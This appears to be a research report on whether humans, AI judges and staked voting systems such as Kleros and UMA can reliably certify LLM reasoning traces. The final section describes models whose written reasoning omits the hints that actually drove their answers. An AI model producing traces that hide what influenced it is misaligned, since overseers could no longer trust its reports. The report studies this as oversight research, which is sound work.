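Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied the effect of showing people a reasoning trace. They asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and paid 25 cents for each right verdict. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper's accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

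| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The full trace increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, so Palod and colleagues seem too harsh in concluding that traces persuade people without informing them. But the trace didn't help people reject wrong answers, which is what a certificate depends on. Arguments on both sides may have helped, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

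Reviewers could learn to distrust an unreliable model if someone told them when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the experimenters had chosen. When people saw the right answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, so people had not learned which assistant to trust.

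TRUST's reviewers also get feedback, but only on how the vote went. If a convincing but unsound step wins the vote, the protocol pays the reviewers who believed it and may penalise those who didn't. Over time, this could teach reviewers to trust the model more.

Using AI reviewers doesn't remove the problem. The title of *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) suggests that a plausible explanation can also mislead models that judge answers about images.

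### Help from AI critics

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to point out errors in code, with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each item. Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT so that the locations of the errors were known.

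CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did, but it reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its comments, and could delete or add to them, wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer false alarms, so the people helped mainly by removing bad objections. In certifying a reasoning trace, that would reduce false rejections but not false acceptances.

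OpenAI also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who reread "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged, but the critic did find errors that a paid reviewer had missed.

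Jain and colleagues got more accurate results from people and a model together than from the model alone by dividing the work between them. Their automated fact-checker was right about 87.7% of sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, about one in seven, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations that the checker had found.

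Another form of help is a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The groups were balanced so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy was about 50% for people who questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer.

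Even with debate, people were much less accurate than a good model working alone. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before it read any debate, though the people had been selected for holding false beliefs and the model hadn't. Reading debates raised its accuracy to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues got their best result for human judges from weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. These results support TRUST's rule that reviewers vote secretly before they see anyone else's verdict.

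Other attempts to help reviewers have failed. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who were shown the checker's arguments for both verdicts did no better than people without help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which more structured help had no overall advantage over consulting the model.

### Deferring to wrong advice

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the sentences that were hardest for the AI checker. On sentences the checker had judged correctly, people without help were right 71.3% of the time, and showing people the checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised that to about 85%. But on sentences the checker had judged incorrectly, the same information made people significantly less accurate than they were without help.

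Showing only the search results and quotations worked better. Accuracy rose to 79.3% when the checker was right and was about the same as without help when the checker was wrong. This benefit disappeared as the reviewers got more practice. By then, showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy overall. An operator who gives reviewers an AI assistant would therefore need to keep testing whether it still helps.

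AI advice can also make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 people to classify political news as left, centre or right, then let them revise their answers after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Agreement between participants rose from 0.18 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Overall, 47% of their answers matched the reference labels both before and after they saw GPT-4's advice. That share rose from 68% to 76% when GPT-4's label matched the reference, and fell from 26% to 18% when GPT-4's label didn't.

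These reference labels describe the publisher's general leaning, so GPT-4 may have been right about some individual articles. But an operator who tracked only agreement would wrongly conclude that the work had improved. People's confidence also rose, whether or not GPT-4 matched the reference.

The same effect can bias an answer key. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), the correct label for each quotation was decided by majority vote among five people. When those people had seen a model's suggestions first, the model scored significantly better against their labels than against labels from people who hadn't seen any suggestions. Whoever writes the answers to gold questions should therefore do so before seeing a model's answers.

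### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

Reviewers may also consult a model when nobody has offered them one. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers on an abstract-summarising task used language models. Summarising is easy to hand over to a chatbot, so this estimate may not generalise well to other work.

Suspected use of language models varies widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign that some were working together or were the same person.

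Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all at least weekly ChatGPT users, with records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. The 5% of workers who used it most accounted for 64% of those submissions. Most workers on a well-run platform therefore seem to do their own work most of the time.

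The rate of chatbot use could be much higher among people who review reasoning traces. Sehgal and colleagues saw more ChatGPT use in longer and better-paid tasks, and reviewing a trace is likely to be both. They also couldn't see whether workers used other chatbots. No one seems to have published a measurement for trace reviewers, although Mercor says it has caught some contractors using AI.

Workers' use of language models is difficult to detect. Xu and Malkin mainly looked for people who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere. Two people who read the answers missed 11 of the workers flagged by copying, pasting or their own admission, and suspected six others. Suspected users didn't finish faster, so a time limit wouldn't have exposed them. Blocking copy and paste seemed to reduce the use of language models on Mechanical Turk, but 29% of the responses were then very poor,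 such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

A pass/fail vote leaves less evidence of AI use than a written response does. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had noticed AI-written responses from crowd workers, most often because of the writing style, which a vote doesn't have. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included multiple-choice answers, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't check. Clients paid for 99.6% of all AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions known to forbid AI.

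### A hundred votes from one model

Staking can make this problem worse. Suppose a model judges 90% of steps correctly and most reviewers on every TRUST panel submit its verdict. The model's verdict is then always the consensus, so a reviewer who copies it earns the full 6 per step. A reviewer who never makes a mistake averages only 5.0 with the worst reputation, before counting the effort of reading. The protocol penalises this reviewer on the steps the model gets wrong, where the panel most needs their vote.

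If a model is wrong 10% of the time and all 100 reviewers on a panel copy it, the panel is also wrong 10% of the time. An operator who mistook the votes for 100 independent judgements, each 90% accurate, would calculate that the chance of a wrong majority is practically zero.

Copying makes a majority vote less reliable even when most reviewers are honest. Suppose 40 of the 100 copy the model, while the other 60 judge for themselves and are each right 80% of the time. When the model is wrong, at least 51 of those 60 must be right to outvote the rest. That happens only about 21% of the time, whereas 100 independent reviewers with the same accuracy would almost always reach the right verdict.

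Ordinary gold questions wouldn't expose reviewers who copy a model's answers, because the model would get most of those questions right. The operator needs to plant errors that the model misses. OpenAI's contractors wrote bugs of this kind for CriticGPT, checking that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. An operator could do the same for reasoning steps, but would have to know which models its reviewers use and replace the questions whenever those models improve.

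Peer prediction needs adjusting as well, because a shared model is another cheap signal that reviewers can coordinate on. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a remedy:

1. The operator asks a language model to judge the same steps.
2. It separates the steps that the model passed from those that the model failed.
3. It applies the chance-corrected rule within each group.

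Reviewers who copy that model always vote "pass" in one group and "fail" in the other. Within a group, they agree on unrelated steps as often as on the same step, so they score zero. Honest reviewers still score above zero because the model's verdict doesn't fully explain their agreement.

The remedy makes honest work more expensive to reward. In this example, it lowers the honest pair's average score from 0.16 to 0.09. The average is only 0.02 on steps that the model passed, because nearly all of them are sound, but those are the steps where a human reviewer could catch an error the model missed.

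Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five language models. When the operator used the same model as the cheating workers, human answers correlated more strongly with each other than the model's repeated answers did, which is the condition for catching simple copying. But the operator's own run didn't remove all the correlation between a model's repeated answers, so the rule can't reliably stop someone who does the work and then mixes their own verdict with the model's. Zhang and colleagues think stopping this would take a substantial number of trusted answers.

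### Automated judges of proofs

If reviewers will ask a model anyway, the operator could ask it directly and save the reviewers' fees. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared AI judges, which could see a reference solution, with expert human grades on 1,000 attempts at Olympiad problems. Three inexpensive open models gave the results below, where a proof counts as sound if its human score was at least 6 out of 7. The error rates follow from the reported precision and recall.

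| Judge | Agrees with the human verdict | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 87.3% | 10% | 19% | $0.004 |
| Majority of three models | 86.3% | 16% | 9% | $0.009 |
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 7% | 22% | $0.009 |

On a sample of 200 proofs, the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict 85.5% of the time and cost $0.16 per proof. In the studies by Dekoninck, Fang and their colleagues, two human judges agreed about 90% of the time, so a second person would match the first only slightly more often than these models do. The comparison of agreement rates is rough because the proofs were different. Ten minutes of an expert's time at $50 an hour costs about $8, nearly a thousand times as much as all three models together.

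The models also tend to pass the same flawed proofs. Individually, they passed about 10%, 18% and 28% of the flawed proofs. If their errors were independent, all three would pass the same flawed proof about 0.5% of the time, but the actual rate was 7%. Some of these may be borderline proofs or mistakes by the human graders. Even so, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed, and Grayzel concludes that such judges "cannot certify that a proof is correct".

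The reference solutions probably helped a lot. Grayzel cites work by Naik and colleagues in which inexpensive judges without a reference were about 10% less accurate than the best models. Someone who wants a new result checked usually has no reference solution.

Automated judges also seem weaker on work that is harder to grade. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of proposed machine learning experiments that differed only by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their verdicts could depend on which proposal came first. They tended to reward specific detail and conventional practice, even when the flaw was in that detail or practice.

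An ordinary crowd is not necessarily a better choice than language models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text classification, language models agreed with the human coders more often than crowd workers did. Human review adds most when the reviewers know the subject, look at items on which the models' verdicts are uncertain or conflict, and judge those items before seeing the verdicts.

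Experts can also add information about proofs that every model has passed, if they notice different errors from the models. About one in seven of the proofs that all three of Grayzel's judges passed is flawed. Suppose an expert reads these proofs, missing 9% of the flawed ones and rejecting 5% of the sound ones. If the expert's misses are unrelated to the models', only 1.6% of the proofs the expert accepts are flawed. If errors that fool three models are also hard for people, and the expert misses half of them, the figure is 8%. If the expert just adopts the verdict of one of the same models, it stays at about one in seven.

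## Staked voting in operation: Kleros, UMA and paid labelling

Kleros and UMA are blockchain systems that have settled real disputes for years. The people who decide these disputes risk their own money, which none of the reviewers in these experiments did. Kleros is a general arbitration court, and UMA decides contested bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on future events.

### How a Kleros jury works

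In an example from Kleros's white paper, Alice files a claim after Bob stops answering her emails. One possible juror is Chief, a software developer in Nairobi who has staked 2,000 PNK, the project's token, in a court for disputes about website quality. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar system, outlines the process:

1. Jurors stake PNK in one of several specialised courts.
2. When someone files a dispute, Kleros draws a panel at random. The more a juror has staked, the likelier they are to get a seat.
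3. The jurors vote in secret, and the option with the most votes wins.
4. The loser can appeal. Each new panel has twice as many seats as the last, plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31.
5. Jurors who voted for the winning option earn the fees, plus the deposits of those who didn't.

Kleros shares out fees and lost deposits separately for each round, but it compares every vote with the final ruling. If only one juror in a round voted for what became the final ruling, that juror therefore collects all the fees and lost deposits from that round. An account of Kleros 2.0 hosted by Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

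TRUST has nothing comparable. Suppose each of three jurors earns a $10 fee and risks a $30 deposit, and one of them expects the other two to reject Alice's valid claim. Voting with them pays $10 if the verdict stands and loses $30 if an appeal overturns it. Voting honestly loses $30 if the verdict stands and pays $90 if it is overturned, so it has the higher expected payoff when the chance of a successful appeal is above 25%. But Alice has to be willing to appeal, and at $10 per juror the second panel costs $70 and the third $150.

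Larger panels make it harder for one person to control the verdict. They don't help when most of the eligible jurors share a mistake, as this calculation shows for independent draws:

| Jurors on the panel | Someone with 30% of the stake gets most of the seats | The majority is wrong when 60% of eligible jurors share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 65% |
| 7 | 13% | 71% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% |

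Kleros reports that it has been live since 2018, has ruled on more than a thousand cases and has over 760 active jurors in 23 courts. If each juror served in only one court, there would be about 33 per court, so a third appeal would need nearly all of them. The cases have included disputes over escrow payments, insurance and curated lists, according to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023). A similar system, Aragon Court, had settled fewer than 50 disputes by then.

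These counts measure how much people use the court but not how often it is right. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so the claim that jurors converge on the truth was still conjecture. Critics have worried that jurors would vote lazily or settle on whatever answer the least sophisticated of them would choose. The project's published response, *Kleros*, argues that lazy voters lose money on average because of the deposits and appeals. That holds only if careful jurors agree with the final ruling more often than lazy ones do.

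### How UMA settles a bet

A Polymarket share in "Yes" pays $1 if the answer to a question is yes, and nothing otherwise. Someone has to declare the answer before anyone gets paid. Polymarket's own staff used to resolve disputes, but the company handed the job to UMA in early 2022, when it settled with US regulators. According to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, relying on scattered voters supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US rules.

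UMA's *FAQs* and its technical documentation describe a system that avoids voting whenever it can:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond.
2. A challenge period follows, usually of two hours to two days. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final without a vote.
3. Anyone who disagrees can post a bond of their own and dispute the answer. On Polymarket, the first dispute normally resets the question so that someone can make a new proposal.
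4. If someone disputes the new proposal as well, the result can depend on a vote of people who have staked UMA's token. They have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 to reveal them. Votes count in proportion to stake.
5. Anyone who voted for a losing answer, or missed the vote, loses 0.1% of their stake to those who voted for the winning one. A successful disputer gets half of the proposer's bond.

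For a UMA vote to settle a question, at least 5 million tokens must take part, and 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer. Otherwise the vote moves to another round, and voters can delete a question that has rolled over four times, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*. UMA has no random jury and no larger panel to appeal to.

UMA's penalty for a wrong vote is small. A voter with $10,000 staked loses $10 for each one but earns about $1,700 a year in staking rewards however they vote, so it would take about 170 wrong votes to cancel a year's rewards. UMA acknowledges that its real protection is the value of the token. It argues that because stakes stay locked for a week, the token's price would crash before anyone who corrupted a result could sell.

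### Disputes, delays and concentrated votes

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses blockchain records to reconstruct Polymarket's history through November 2025. Of 159,447 proposals, 1,604 (about 1%) drew a dispute. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a share of about 1.5% for UMA as a whole. Polymarket's spokeswoman told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. These figures are compatible because most first disputes only reset the question. Nechepurenko counts 253 disputes over replacement proposals, or about one for every 720 questions.

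Mint reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket bets triggered disputes in roughly the first four months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

A second dispute took a median of 2.8 to 3.7 days to settle, depending on the version of Polymarket's software. When nobody objected, the result was usually recorded within ten minutes of the challenge period ending. Handling easy cases this way takes few resources, but somebody has to notice which cases are hard.

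The 65% rule guarantees high turnout among staked tokens whenever a vote produces a result, but a few large holders can account for most of that turnout. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass any result. The Journal's analysis likewise found that ten wallets cast over half the votes in most disputes. If the top five hold a similar share of the stake, they could also block any result by voting together.

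Voters can bet on the questions they decide. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, according to the Journal, and in more than 300 disputes over one year, nearly a fifth of the total, at least one voter had money on the outcome. A voter known as Scout lost a place on the committee of a vote-pooling service over allegations of earlier market manipulation. Scout denied manipulating markets but admitted routinely betting on such disputes, and argued that people without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research. A bet does give voters a reason to study the question, but also a reason to vote for the answer that pays them.

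These votes aren't independent, even though the ballots are secret. UMA's voters argue about disputes on Discord before voting, and the voting app shows them a language model's summary of the discussion. UMA's voter guide warns that some commenters may be trying to influence the vote for profit. It also tells voters not to follow the market odds, but suggests extra research before voting against strong odds. The odds partly reflect traders' guesses about how UMA's voters will vote, so voters who defer to the odds may be following a prediction of their own behaviour.

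### The Ukraine minerals dispute

In March 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Malwa (2025) reports in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the implied probability of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although neither side had announced an agreement. The market's trading volume was about $7 million, but this counts every trade, so the profit available from a wrong result was smaller.

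Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the case in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* to show how settlement can fail when the evidence is public. Someone proposed "Yes" before the deadline, although there was no qualifying deal. Someone else challenged the proposal, as the system is designed to work, but the voters accepted it even though UMA's ballot includes a "too early" option for this situation.

Many users blamed a "whale", a holder of enough tokens to sway the vote. *Accord* says that one actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome. UMA required a simple majority at the time, so "Yes" also needed about a third of the remaining votes. Those voters may have read the rules differently, or followed the price or the whale. *SoK* cites the dispute as an example of how voters might fear to vote for the truth when large holders visibly back a wrong answer. The ballot is secret, but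 a whale can still announce its position.

A simplified example shows why users suspected manipulation. Someone who bought 100,000 "Yes" shares at 9 cents would have paid $9,000 and made a profit of $91,000 when "Yes" won. If they also had $1 million staked in UMA, voting "Yes" and losing would have cost them $1,000 in penalties. Because "Yes" won, UMA instead penalised those who had voted against it. The token would have had to lose more than 9% of its value for the loss on their stake to cancel the profit. The example shows that manipulation could have been profitable, but not that anyone did it for money.

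Polymarket told users on Discord that the result was unexpected and had come too soon. But it stood by UMA's voting process and refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". It promised clearer rules and asked users for suggestions. In 2026, the Journal asked Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, about manipulation more generally. A spokesman said the foundation had never seen credible evidence of any, and attributed the complaints to a small number of traders who had lost money.

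### What changed afterwards

UMA raised the threshold from a simple majority to 65% in May 2025. It also began showing voters Polymarket's clarifications of the rules and reminding them to check claims for themselves. Under the new threshold, a voter with 25% of the stake needs about 53% of the remaining stake to vote the same way, up from a third. A persuasive wrong answer could still win that share. An attacker would need 65% of the staked tokens, or fewer if other voters make the same mistake. UMA's documentation overstates this requirement as 65% of all UMA tokens.

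Polymarket later moved to a version of the system in which only approved addresses can normally propose answers. To qualify, an address must have made at least five proposals in the last six months and been right more than 95% of the time. This restriction should reduce premature proposals, which cause more than half of all challenges according to Liu and colleagues, but it doesn't change the voting process.

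The largest disputes since then have been about what words mean. One market, with over $200 million in trading, was on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and UMA's voters decided this wasn't a suit. *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that traders who had bet $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its own US platform in 2025 disagreed that December about whether a limited test counted. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace.

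Another 2026 market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. A regulatory filing showed that it had sold 32 bitcoin in the relevant period. But Polymarket had added a clarification that the sale needed public confirmation by the deadline, and UMA's voters upheld "No". One trader quoted in The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* argued that the voters had to apply Polymarket's rules as written, even if they thought the result ridiculous. ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* reports that two users have sued, alleging that Polymarket changed the rules after the event. If the trader is right, the voters applied the rule correctly and the problem lay with Polymarket, which wrote it.

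Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, affecting 1,350 questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, but some came after a dispute had reset the question.

Polymarket is also preparing to rely less on UMA. Its rebuilt system, which it planned to use for new markets from 2 November 2026, can take results from UMA, the data service Chainlink or other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). An automatic feed can settle a bet on the price of bitcoin, but not a dispute over whether an outfit counts as a suit.

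### Why a 99.9% match is not 99.9% accuracy

In November 2025, 99.9% of first proposals on the newest software version Nechepurenko studied matched the final result, with only 28 of 27,102 differing. An undisputed proposal automatically becomes the final result, so this figure leaves out any errors that nobody disputed. Nechepurenko warns that such figures are not unconditional accuracy estimates. The 95% record that proposers need for approval has the same problem if UMA measures it against settled results.

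Agreement among voters is no better as a measure. UMA defines the correct vote as the one that reaches consensus, so its records show the winning side as right in every dispute, including the one over Ukraine's minerals. A large majority may mean that the question was clear, or that most of the tokens belonged to people who thought alike or had the same bets. In a dispute over whether Israel's ceasefire with Lebanon counted as one with Hezbollah, 87% of tokens went to "Yes", which shows how UMA read the rules but not whether that reading was right.

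*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) compared UMA's decisions on 259 disputed Polymarket questions with the answers of five language models, which could search the web only for information from before UMA's decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's result in 89.6% of cases, and GPT-4o matched it in 78.4%. DeepSeek and UMA differed on 27 questions. If each question had one right answer, at least one of the two was wrong each time, but the study doesn't show which. It also doesn't rule out shared mistakes on the other 232, since the models may have read the same news reports and traders' arguments as the voters.

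Measuring accuracy would require people who know neither the result nor the market price to answer a random sample of settled questions, including undisputed ones. A staked protocol for reasoning traces would need the same kind of audit, because its records could show near-perfect agreement however many unsound steps it approved.

### What labelling companies do instead

Companies that supply human labels usually control quality without asking workers for a deposit. They screen applicants, mix in gold questions, have a second person review the work, and stop giving tasks to people who do badly. OpenAI used most of these controls for its mathematics labels, and Hard2Verify relied on repeated review.

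| | Kleros | UMA on Polymarket | Labelling companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A random panel, drawn by stake | Anyone with staked tokens, weighted by stake | Workers chosen by the company or its client |
| What makes a verdict wrong | The final ruling goes the other way | The vote goes the other way | A gold answer, a second reviewer or the client disagrees |
| What a wrong verdict costs | A deposit | 0.1% of the stake | Possibly wages or the account |
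| How to contest the result | Appeal to a larger panel | No larger panel, though Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA | Usually up to the company |

Losing an account can be a much heavier penalty than UMA's slashing. The worker who complained of losing $3,000 in unpaid wages lost as much as a UMA voter with $3 million staked would lose for one wrong vote. The platform also judged the case itself, and would save money by ruling against the worker. A staked protocol with published rules could treat workers more fairly if its verdicts were reliable.

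Withholding pay deters careless work only if someone detects it, and the usual controls miss a lot of it. Clients on Prolific paid for nearly all the work that involved ChatGPT, and published fact-checking benchmarks still contain wrong labels.

No independent study seems to have measured whether labellers become more accurate when they have to post a stake. For checking reasoning, the labelling companies' methods have one advantage over UMA's, which is that a gold answer or an expert reviewer can show that most workers were wrong, whereas UMA's rule defines the majority answer as correct.

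### How far this carries over to reasoning

The vote on whether Ukraine had signed a deal went wrong even though disputes about public events are a favourable case for a crowd. Anyone could have looked up the answer, and traders with money on "No" had every reason to point out that no deal had been signed. A step in a topology proof may have only a few competent readers, so a panel drawn from token holders would be closer to the case in the last column of the Kleros table, where the chance of error rises with panel size. Specialised courts could help, but only if enough specialists joined them.

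Disputes about wording can also arise when people check reasoning traces, since experts who check proofs disagree about whether a skipped justification or a harmless slip counts as an error. An operator would have to define what counts as an error before anyone votes and apply later clarifications only to new traces. Otherwise, reviewers could lose money for following the rules they were given.

Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone post a bond to escalate a result to a trusted second tier, which would slash the stake behind an incorrect vote and use it to compensate the people who lost out. The stake needed to control a vote would have to be at least as large as the possible gain from a wrong result. In simulations based on Polymarket and UMA data, 99% of the markets that met this condition needed no more than about $120 in voter rewards under baseline assumptions, and less than $500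 when checking was expensive.

A prediction market's operator can use the amount bet on a question to estimate the possible gain from a wrong ruling. The gain from getting a flawed reasoning trace approved is much harder to estimate because it could range from a reviewer's fee to the value of a medical product. The second tier would also need experts who can recognise the error. If they can do so reliably, a buyer might do better to have them read the trace from the start.

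UMA's method of voting only on disputed claims would save money on checking traces, but it needs someone with a reason to object. On Polymarket, that is often a trader who stands to lose money. A flawed trace with a right answer may not hurt anyone immediately, so the objector's main reward would be a share of the proposer's bond. With bonds of $750 on each side, as on Polymarket in March 2025, a successful disputer gains $375 and an unsuccessful one loses $750. Disputing a step therefore pays only if the chance that voters will agree is more than two thirds. An expert who is certain that a step is unsound, but thinks voters have only an even chance of agreeing, would expect to lose about $188 on average by disputing it.

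## What remains unproved when every step has been approved

Some arguments fail even though a careful reviewer would be right to approve every step. An expert then has no unsound step to dispute, so better pay and larger stakes would not expose the error.

### Errors hidden by dividing the trace

Suppose a model is solving x² = 3x and its trace contains these two steps:

1. If x is not zero, dividing both sides by x gives x = 3.
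2. Since x = 3, the only solution is 3.

Suppose a reasoning trace solves x² = 3x in two steps. The first step assumes x is not 0 and divides both sides by x to get x = 3. The second gives x = 3 as the full answer. The first step is correct, and the second looks correct to a reviewer who sees "x = 3" without the condition. The answer is wrong because x = 0 is also a solution. A program that substitutes 3 into the equation would miss the error too, because both sides equal 9.

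Any design that hides most of a trace from each reviewer runs this risk. TRUST does so to protect the provider's secrets, but it also shows reviewers the steps directly above their own. That would be enough here, because the second reviewer would see the words "if x is not zero" and could ask what happens when it is. But the condition may be one step further back:

1. Assume that x is not zero.
2. Cancelling the common factor gives x = 3.
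3. Therefore 3 is the only solution.

The reviewer of step 2 sees the assumption and rightly passes the cancellation. The reviewer of step 3 sees the cancellation but not the assumption, so can't tell whether the common factor could be zero. In another problem, x might be the side length of a square, and step 1 might point out that it can't be zero. Step 3 would then be right. Steps 2 and 3 could be worded identically in both traces, so a reviewer who gives step 3 the same verdict in both must be wrong in one of them.

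A link from step 3 back to step 1 would solve the problem, but the software may not create one. According to *TRUST*, the software infers links from grammar, references to earlier material and phrases such as "therefore" and "using the above". A step that drops an assumption doesn't refer to it, so this method could easily miss the link. The final checks on the graph look for loops, pieces cut off from the goal and branches that end at the wrong level, so a graph with a missing link can pass them all.

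Contradictions between distant steps are also hard to catch. If a 20-step trace is a simple chain and each reviewer sees one step and the step before it, only 19 of the 190 pairs of steps reach the same reviewer. TRUST fails any trace with an unresolved contradiction, but only the software that divides the trace receives all of it, so catching most contradictions would depend on that software.

Reviewers could decline to judge a step if they noticed that they lacked the context to do so, but language models often fail to notice this. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether formal versions of mathematical statements meant the same as the originals. For 85 items, the team withheld information needed to decide. The best model recognised only 28.2% as undecidable and gave a definite verdict on the rest. People may do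 better, but TRUST's reviewers can vote only "pass" or "fail".

One remedy is to state in every step the assumptions it still depends on. Step 2 would then read "given that x is not zero, x = 3", and the reviewer of step 3 would see the condition. *TRUST* already has a similar check for systems of AI agents that send each other messages. It compares what one agent sent with what the next one used, looking for altered values, changed meanings, and invented or lost information. The white paper doesn't apply this check to the steps of a single trace.

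Carrying assumptions forward would show each reviewer more of the trace, especially in long arguments with many conditions. The provider could instead let a few experts read the whole trace under a confidentiality agreement. That would give up some secrecy, but it is more reliable because it doesn't require software to predict which earlier steps a reviewer will need.

### Whether the trace reflects how the model got its answer

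Even someone who reads the whole trace sees only what the model wrote. To learn whether the text reflects what produced the answer, researchers can change the question and see what happens. A typical experiment has three stages:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

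If the switch to C wasn't random, the hint caused it, and a trace that argues for C on other grounds leaves out something that affected the answer.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt can sway a model's answer even when its written reasoning never mentions them. For example, a model shown several sample questions whose answer is always (A) may choose (A) again and justify it some other way. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that these models acknowledged what had influenced them as little as 25% of the time.

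If a model often fails to mention the hints it uses, a trace that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose a model relies on a leaked answer in 10% of its traces and mentions the leak in a quarter of those. If reviewers throw out every trace that mentions the leak, 7.7% of the remaining traces still rely on the leaked answer.

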